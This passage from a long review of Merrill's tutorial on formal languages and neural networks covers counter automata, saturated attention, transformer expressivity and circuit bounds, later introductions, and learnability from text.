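Merrill proves that the simple RNN and the GRU recognize exactly the regular languages. For the LSTM, he gives only a lower and an upper bound. An LSTM can recognize any language that a simplified counter automaton can, where the counter updates depend only on the current symbol, but it can't recognize a language that needs more than about log n bits of memory. Merrill first gave the upper bound as the counter languages, without defining them, and later corrected it. This is why the tutorial says only that saturated LSTMs "closely resemble"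 counter automata.

The table agrees with an experiment on reversing strings, a task that needs n bits. Yiding Hao and colleagues trained networks on strings of about 10 symbols and tested them on strings of about 50. A network with a stack scored 100%, while a plain LSTM scored 73.3%.

### Saturated attention

If an attention mechanism gives three positions similarity scores of 2, 1 and 2, their weights are about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the weights to about 0.5, 0.00002 and 0.5. As the multiplier grows toward infinity, the weights approach an equal split among the positions with the highest score, and the output approaches the average of their value vectors.

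These ties allow a transformer to count. If every position has the same key, every position gets the same weight, and the output is the average of the values. If the value is 1 for each a and 0 for each b, that average is the proportion of a's in the string, which is 0.5 for aabb. Merrill describes a transformer that recognizes aⁿbⁿ with one attention head, or separate attention calculation, for the a's and another for the b's, then compares the results. As he describes it, the transformer would also accept abab, so it needs a further check on the order of the symbols. It also has to detect very small differences, because one extra a in a string of about 1,000 symbols separates the two proportions by 0.001.

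The table leaves out transformers because their memory depends on assumptions about details such as positional encodings. An attention layer can access the whole string, and storing a string of length n takes n bits. But a head that averages 0s and 1s returns only the fraction of 1s.

### Rational recurrences

Hao Peng and colleagues proposed another link between networks and automata in 2018. They call a recurrent network *rational* if weighted automata can compute each entry of its hidden state. Such a network can run faster because its update is simple. Convolutional networks are rational, and so is the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a simplified LSTM whose gates depend on the last few tokens but not on its own state. Saturated simple RNNs and GRUs are rational because they are finite automata.

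Peng and colleagues suspected that LSTMs are not rational. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues proved this for saturated LSTMs in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020), using a function that counts a's minus b's but never goes below 0. To compute it on a string of a's followed by b's, the LSTM opens its input gate on a b only if the count is positive. On aabbb, the cell state goes 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. A QRNN can't make the update depend on the count, so its count would end at −1.

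No weighted automaton can compute this function, because its Hankel matrix has infinite rank. One corner of the matrix is:

| Beginning | ending ε | ending b | ending bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each further row has a 1 in a column where all the rows above it have 0, so no combination of them can produce it. Weighted automata can also do things that saturated LSTMs can't, such as converting binary numerals to their values. The value can double with each digit, while an LSTM's counters change by at most 1 per symbol.

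### Do trained networks count?

Weiss and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces counting. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to accept or reject strings, using aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 as positive examples. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, but the GRU accepted strings with one extra b when n exceeded 38. On 1,000 test strings with n up to about 200, many of them near misses, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the scores were 98.6% and 86.9%.

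Plots of the LSTM's cell state showed individual cells rising steadily through the a's and falling through the b's. The counting was imprecise because the gates weren't fully saturated. An LSTM that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b would be off by a whole unit after 100 of each. The training task may also have contributed to the GRU's failure. In the experiment on aⁿbⁿc described earlier, GRUs and simple RNNs did count to about 2,200 without noise. Merrill suggests that they succeeded because he trained them to predict each next symbol, which gives a network much more guidance than a single label for a long string.

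Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested bracket languages, where a count can rise and fall many times. They trained networks with three to eight hidden units on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. At each step, the network had to predict which symbols could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. Besides 1-Dyck and 2-Dyck, they used "shuffles", in which two or six 1-Dyck strings with different brackets are interleaved freely. A shuffle needs one counter per bracket type but no stack. These are the median scores over ten runs, in percent, on strings of 52 to 100 symbols:

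| Language | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle of two | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle of six | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| 2-Dyck | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

As Merrill's account would lead one to expect, the LSTM did well on the languages for which counters are enough and failed on the others. But its failure on 2-Dyck is weaker evidence for that account than it looks, because its median was only 31.29% even on new strings no longer than those in training, and a theorem about strings of unlimited length doesn't explain that.

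### Does training push networks toward saturation?

Merrill expects ordinary training to lead to something like a saturated network because the weights grow during training. The norm of a network's weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures their overall size. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) tracked the norm through 104 saved versions of T5, a transformer with 220 million weights trained by Google on text. The norm grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps, so it doubled whenever the number of steps quadrupled. The paper also proves that if all the weights keep growing without limit at the same rate, the network converges to a saturated network.

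They then compared the internal vectors of trained transformers with those of the same models after multiplying every weight by 1,000. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In the final layer, T5 and another model, XLNet, scored at least 0.9, RoBERTa scored 0.65, and BERT scored lower. Untrained versions scored about 0, except for T5, an exception the tutorial doesn't mention, but training raised T5's score too. Small transformers that they trained themselves reached 1.00. Most attention heads in these small models either attended to about one position or spread their attention over the whole available text. Counting with saturated attention requires the second pattern.

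The similarity scores are better evidence than the growth rate. Merrill notes in a footnote that a random walk's distance from its starting point also grows in proportion to √t. Merrill and colleagues took the increasing similarity between successive versions of T5 as a sign that the weights were settling on a direction. But similarity also increases in a random walk, even though in many dimensions the walk's direction from its starting point still changes by about 45 degrees each time the number of steps doubles.

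According to another footnote, if the step size (how much training changes the weights at each step) shrinks exponentially, the norm keeps growing but approaches a finite limit. For example, if each step is half as long as the one before, the total distance is never more than twice the first step. Saturation would then remain partial no matter how long training continued. All this evidence comes from transformers. For LSTMs, Merrill cites Chihiro Shibata and colleagues, who found that the gates of models trained on ordinary text cluster around discrete values.

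### Does training favour exact counting?

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) asked whether the usual training objectives favour the exact solution. Following the recipe by Weiss and colleagues, they built an LSTM by hand with three hidden units that handles aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings. The network that did best on the validation data had seen n up to 21 in training and first failed at n = 73. For n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

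The training objectives were part of the problem. Without a penalty on the weights, a trained network achieved a slightly lower training error than the exact, hand-built one (0.357 against 0.358) by fitting accidents of the sample, and its test accuracy was only 65%. Penalties on large weights are a standard way to discourage such overfitting, but they made the problem worse because the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to saturate its gates. Under a penalty on squared weights, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the best trained one.

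This complicates Merrill's suggestion that his theory describes regularized networks. Noise favours saturated solutions, but penalizing large weights pushes networks away from them. Lan and colleagues got the opposite ranking with an objective that sums the prediction error and the number of bits needed to write down the weights. The hand-built network scored about 3,900 and the best trained one about 5,900, where lower is better. However, gradient descent can't minimize this objective directly, and they examined only the area around a few networks, so better or worse solutions may exist elsewhere.

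An LSTM can also score well on a test without having learned to count. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the average accuracy was 99.28% when the negative examples were random strings, but 74.35% when they were near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ. An LSTM with random recurrent weights, in which only the final classifier was trained, did just as well on the near misses, with 74.48%. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained passed a test with near misses, but the test strings were only about twice as long as the training strings.

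*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) objects that the theorems are about recognizers, but researchers often train networks to predict symbols or transform strings. The objection applies to Merrill's counting experiment and to the work of Suzgun and colleagues, whose networks received only strings from the language. It doesn't apply to the work of Weiss and colleagues.

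Butoi and colleagues trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to recognize 18 languages. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500, and many of the negative examples were slightly altered members of the language. For each architecture, the best of 40 networks reached 100% accuracy only on some regular languages and on Majority, the strings of 0s and 1s with more 1s than 0s. Recognizing Majority requires only one counter. The LSTM scored 100% on it and the simple RNN 95%. No network perfectly recognized a language that requires a stack.

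But the best simple RNN outscored the best LSTM, 96% to 83%, on Bucket Sort, another counting task. In this task, a sequence of digits from 1 to 5 is followed by the same digits in sorted order. Five counters are enough to check such a string, but no finite automaton can check strings of every length.

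## How is it used as an introduction, and what must a reader now add?

Little is recorded about how people have used the tutorial. Lena Strobl, Merrill and three co-authors mention it in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* as one of several broader overviews, and describe their own work as "narrower, but deeper". DuSell cites it at the start of a chapter in the doctoral thesis *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023), as the last of six works on the links between recurrent networks and automata, but cites textbooks for the standard theorems about automata.

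In *Merrill 2021*, a set of study notes from September 2021, a newcomer calls the tutorial a "really nice overview" and follows it almost section by section. The newcomer correctly explains why one counter per bracket type isn't enough for 2-Dyck, and also had to work out why context-free languages are called that, which the tutorial doesn't explain.

The notes are less detailed in the second half. They omit rational recurrences and the section on transformers, and leave the section on saturated stack networks blank. They also call saturated simple RNNs "empirically equivalent" to finite automata. That equivalence is a theorem about idealized networks, and only the resemblance to trained networks is empirical. This is one person's reading, but Merrill's whole argument depends on the distinction between what is proved about idealized networks and what is observed in trained ones.

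### Later introductions

Newer introductions cover much of the same ground. Rycolab's *Formal Language Theory and Neural Networks* was a 2023 summer-school course with notes and exercises. Some of the same people then taught a tutorial at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with Merrill among the eight presenters. In the tutorial's outline, *Computational Expressivity of Neural Language Models*, Butoi, Chan and colleagues (2024) object to treating language models as recognizers at all. A language model gives every string a probability, so it defines a distribution over strings rather than a set of them.

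A recognizer leaves out how probable each string is. Suppose one model writes another a with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stops, while a second model continues with probability 9/10. Both can produce every string in a*, so they define the same set, but the second model's strings are nine times as long on average. One can also turn a model into a set by keeping only the strings in which every symbol, including the end marker, has at least some minimum probability, but the set then depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the second model gives a*, but with 0.2 it gives the empty set, because its probability of stopping is always 0.1.

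The weighted automata in the tutorial can also define probability distributions over strings. If an automaton's weights aren't negative and its scores for all strings add up to a finite, positive total, dividing each score by that total gives the string's probability. DuSell defines weighted automata this way from the start, while Merrill uses them only as encoders.

For transformers, a reader can turn to two guides that are more specialized. The survey by Strobl and colleagues compares results that seem to conflict because they assume different kinds of attention, position information or numerical precision. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build the networks that such results rely on. Its recipes include doing arithmetic and logic in feed-forward layers and using attention to look up a particular position, and it ends with complete constructions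 for Dyck languages. Merrill co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent judgments of his approach.

*NLP Theory* (Anastasopoulos, 2025), the syllabus of a doctoral seminar at George Mason University, lists the survey as optional preparation for the classes on transformers but doesn't list the tutorial. The instructor planned to teach the preliminaries in class, including formal languages, logic and circuits. Most recent results on transformers use logic or circuits, neither of which the tutorial introduces.

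### Does a transformer need positional encodings?

Merrill writes that without positional encodings a transformer couldn't recognize even a*b, the strings of a's followed by a single b. He gives no proof, but the claim is easy to prove for a network that takes its answer from the last token's vector.

The strings ab and abab both consist of half a's and half b's. Without position information, all a's start with one vector and all b's with another. Attention returns a weighted average, which doesn't change if there are twice as many of each token. So after every layer, the a's in abab have the same vector as the a in ab, and the b's match in the same way. Both strings end in b, so the network gives them the same answer, although only ab belongs to the language.

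Some networks take their answer from a special marker at the start of the string instead. The marker occurs only once, so it makes up a smaller share of the tokens in abab than in ab, and the network can use this difference to distinguish the two strings. But it can't distinguish aab from aba, which contain the same tokens in a different order.

Neither argument applies to a network that has the marker but takes its answer from the last token. By comparing the number of b's with the single marker, it can check that there is exactly one b, and it can also check that the last token is a b. Those two conditions define a*b, so Merrill's claim is false for this design. A better example is a*b*, any number of a's followed by any number of b's. The strings aabb and abab have the same number of each token and the same last token, so none of these designs can tell them apart.

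All of this assumes that each token can attend to the whole string. Models that generate text use *causal masking*, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As Yang and colleagues note, attention with equal weights then gives the average over the string so far. At each a, the network can therefore compute the share of b's among the tokens so far. In aabb that share is 0 at both a's, while in abab it is 1/3 at the second a, which shows that an a came after a b. A second layer can check whether this happened at any a. Adding this check would correct Merrill's transformer for aⁿbⁿ, which would otherwise also accept abab.

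Masking alone still doesn't make a*b recognizable. Without a start marker, the network can't distinguish b from bb, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are.

### Hahn's limits on attention

Parity is the language of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. A two-state automaton recognizes it by changing state at every 1. Merrill reports Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that a transformer can't recognize parity or Dyck languages if each attention head can attend to only a bounded number of positions. Hahn showed that one can fix some input symbols so that they draw the heads' attention. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is, but parity depends on all of them.

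Ordinary "soft" attention gives some weight to every position, and Merrill mentions only "a similar probabilistic result" for it. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues give the conditions in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report on a July 2025 research seminar. The positional encodings must be bounded, and the functions applied at each position must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning a small change in the input can't cause a disproportionately large change in the output. Changing one symbol in a string of length n then changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. For parity, changing one bit always reverses the correct answer, so the outputs for accepted and rejected strings must get closer and closer as strings get longer.

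This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity at every length. They also used layer normalization, which rescales each vector, to keep the transformer's answers confident. This keeps them confident at every length only if the normalization is not Lipschitz-continuous, which requires setting a small constant in its formula to zero. Strobl and colleagues write in their survey that every implementation they know of uses a positive constant.

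The tutorial's "cannot recognize" is right for hard attention, but for soft attention a reader should take it to mean that, under Hahn's conditions, the network can't be both correct and confident at every length. Training is a separate obstacle. The survey cites experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols.

### How much can a transformer compute?

Merrill ends the tutorial with five open questions. The first is whether there can be a more complete theory of what transformers can represent and which solutions they favour. Researchers have made the most progress on what transformers can represent.

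The main result compares transformers with *threshold circuits*. These are networks of logic gates, some of which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length n. Merrill and others proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately and uses numbers with about log n bits. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and threshold gates can easily compute the sums and comparisons inside each layer.

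Parity is in TC⁰. One layer of gates can test whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and further layers can check whether the exact number is odd. The bound therefore doesn't explain the trouble with parity, but it probably rules out some other regular languages. One example is the task of deciding whether a list of rearrangements of five cups returns them to their original order. A finite automaton needs only 120 states for this, one for each order. Yet no circuit family in TC⁰ can do it unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most researchers believe the two are different, though Barcelo and colleagues list the question as unresolved. Threshold circuits can check 2-Dyck, however, so the ranking of languages by memory used for recurrent networks doesn't carry over to transformers.

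A transformer can do more if it writes intermediate steps before answering (*chain of thought*). Barcelo and colleagues sketch how it can then imitate a Turing machine. Each new token records what the machine just wrote and which way its head moved. The transformer adds up the moves so far to find the head's position, then reads the symbol there by attending to the last token written when the head was at that position. Because the tape is spread over many tokens, the numbers need only about log n bits when the running time is polynomial in the input length n. This avoids the extreme precision that the 1992 proof for recurrent networks needed.

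The number of steps makes a large difference:

| Transformer, for inputs of length n | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Answers immediately | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Writes about log n steps | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Writes about n steps | every regular language, among others |
| Writes polynomially many steps | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Adds polynomially many blank tokens | exactly TC⁰ |
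| Repeats its layers about log n times | every regular language, among others |

A chain of about log n steps doesn't help because there are so few possible chains that a circuit can check them all at once and pick the one the transformer would have written. For example, with two possible tokens and an input of 1,024 symbols, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains of ten steps.

Two 2025 papers by Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, cover the last two rows. Padding the input with blank tokens lets a transformer do more work in parallel but doesn't give it more sequential steps. Repeating layers does add sequential steps, and a few are enough to simulate an automaton on a long input. Each symbol the automaton reads can be treated as a table that gives the next state for every current state. Each round of combining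 neighbouring tables in pairs halves their number, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 symbols. With both padding and a number of repetitions that grows as a power of log n, transformers can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

Recurrent networks have also returned in a new form. A *linear RNN* updates its state by hₜ₊₁ = Aₜhₜ + Bxₜ, without a function such as tanh, so hardware can process many tokens in parallel. If the matrix A is the same at every step, as in S4, or is diagonal, as in Mamba, the network can again solve only problems in TC⁰. If each token has its own unrestricted matrix, the network can recognize every regular language. To compute parity, for example, the matrix for 1 swaps the two entries of the state and the matrix for 0 leaves them unchanged. A weighted automaton also updates its state with a matrix for each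 token, so the tutorial's material on weighted automata is more useful now than it was in 2021. The tutorial's point about memory still applies because, as Barcelo and colleagues note, a linear RNN has bounded memory and can't retrieve arbitrary earlier tokens, which a transformer can do by attention.

Researchers now understand well what several idealized transformers can compute, although Barcelo and colleagues write that a unified theory is not yet in sight. Much less is known about which of these computations transformers will learn in training.

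### An alternative to the Chomsky hierarchy

Merrill also asked whether deep learning could motivate a different way of ranking languages by complexity. One candidate uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the positions in a string that meet some condition and then compare the counts. Any language that a C-RASP program recognizes can also be recognized by a transformer. A C-RASP program can check 1-Dyck by counting brackets as a counter automaton does. C-RASP can't define 2-Dyck, because matching brackets by type requires comparing pairs of positions, and each condition can refer to only one position.

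Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested whether this ranking predicts anything about ordinary text. They trained transformers briefly on a formal language before training them on English web text. Their hypothesis was that the best formal language would have nested or crossing dependencies like those of natural language and would also be definable in C-RASP. They compared four:

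| Language | Chomsky hierarchy | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | context-free | yes |
| k-Dyck | context-free | no |
| Shuffle of k 1-Dyck strings | context-sensitive | yes |
| ww (any string repeated once) | context-sensitive | no |

Starting on the shuffle language, with 64 types of bracket, gave a model of 160 million weights its lowest error on held-out English text. This took only 500 training steps, followed by 10,000 on English. Starting with ww or random strings led to a higher error than training on English alone. A model with 1 billion weights that started on the shuffle language needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone, or 33% fewer.

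The structure of the shuffle language mattered as well as its statistics. Hu and colleagues generated imitations that matched how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred in it but ignored its bracket rule. All of these helped less than the shuffle language itself. Past a certain point, more training on brackets made the models worse at English, and even the best version did worse on some kinds of grammatical judgment.

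The ranking of the other languages fits the hypothesis less well. k-Dyck came second, ahead of 1-Dyck, even though C-RASP can't define k-Dyck and 1-Dyck meets both conditions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 1-Dyck has only two symbols and the others have 128. Four languages are also too few to establish a new hierarchy. The tutorial's counter automata would divide these four the same way C-RASP does, since counters can recognize 1-Dyck and the shuffle but not k-Dyck or ww.

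Merrill especially wanted a theory that would also apply to strings of bounded length. Every language is finite once there is a maximum length, so the usual classes collapse into one. Asking how large a network must be for a given maximum length partly addresses this problem. Yang and colleagues state the required size for their constructions wherever it depends on the length, and the results on repeated layers similarly relate depth to length. These results don't yet amount to a general theory.

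### Can formal models make networks easier to interpret?

One approach to recurrent networks is to extract an automaton from them. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this with Angluin's L* algorithm, using a trained network as the teacher. The network answers membership queries by classifying strings. To look for counterexamples, the method compares the proposed automaton with a simplified version of the network that groups similar hidden states. Even if the search finds no difference, the automaton may still classify some strings differently from the network.

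Before starting such a search, a reader can check the Hankel matrix. Merrill points out that the rank of any finite block is a lower bound on the number of states in a weighted automaton that computes the function exactly. If a modest block already has rank 10,000, any exact automaton needs at least 10,000 states, which is too many to read.

Transformers are harder to treat this way because, as Butoi and colleagues observe, they don't keep an internal state as they process input. An alternative is to translate them into logic. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that any transformer with suitably limited precision has an equivalent formula in first-order logic with majority, a logic that can count positions. But a formula translated from billions of weights would be no easier to read than the weights.

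Hu and colleagues also tried to locate the part of the network that had learned the brackets. They removed half of the attention heads, keeping those most useful for the shuffle language. After training on English, the remaining half still predicted text and judged grammar better than randomly chosen halves did. This shows that the model reused heads it had developed for brackets, but it doesn't show what rule those heads follow. Merrill's question has useful partial answers for small recurrent networks but is still largely open for large transformers.

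### What can a system learn from text alone?

Merrill's fourth question is about the limits on learning grammatical structure or meaning from strings. In the tutorial's section on learning, the learner either sees examples labeled as inside or outside the language or can ask questions. But language models are mostly trained only on strings that people wrote. The George Mason course requires a classic paper on this situation, Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967).

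Gold's learner sees the strings of an unknown language one by one and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language. For example, the language might be a* or any finite set of strings of a's. If it contains only a, aa and aaa, a learner that guesses a* after seeing all three is wrong, and no later example will correct it. If the language is a*, a learner that always guesses the finite set seen so far will never settle on it. Gold proved that no strategy works for all of these languages. Anastasopoulos pairs Gold's result with a more encouraging one from 2024 by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. If the learner only has to produce new valid strings, without identifying the language, it can succeed for any countable list of infinite languages.

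Merrill and three colleagues partly answered the question of meaning in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They imagined a learner that can find out from text whether two expressions are equal in a given context, much as a line of code can assert that two values match. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions mean the same thing. If values can change with context, as a variable's value can, there are languages for which no algorithm can do this.

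Real text contains other clues to meaning, so that result doesn't show that language models can't learn it. In 2022 Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen argued that one could tell which sentences entail which others from an ideal language model's probabilities, if speakers avoid saying what is already implied. Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on actual models in 2024. It detected entailment well above chance, but it worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. They concluded that people repeat themselves more often than the theory had assumed, for instance when explaining something. Researchers have now proved precise theorems about simplified learners, but these don't settle what models learn from human text.

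### Can formal language theory identify spurious patterns?

A model may learn to label any film review containing "amazing" as positive, which fails on "amazing that anyone finished it". Merrill wanted to know whether formal language theory could separate such shortcuts from valid patterns. *Competency Problems* (2021), by Matt Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, proposes that in tasks requiring real understanding of language, no single word should give any information about the right label by itself, so any such correlation counts as spurious.

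The test for this is statistical. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive, but 52% of those containing a certain word are. If 100 reviews contain the word, the excess is only 0.4 standard errors and could easily be chance, but if 10,000 do, it is 4 standard errors. Small biases in how people write examples therefore become easier to detect, and easier for a model to exploit, as datasets grow.

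The criterion is demanding, since "amazing" does occur more often in praise than in complaints. It also covers only simple features such as single words and uses no automata or language classes. Merrill's question of whether formal language theory can make this distinction is still open.
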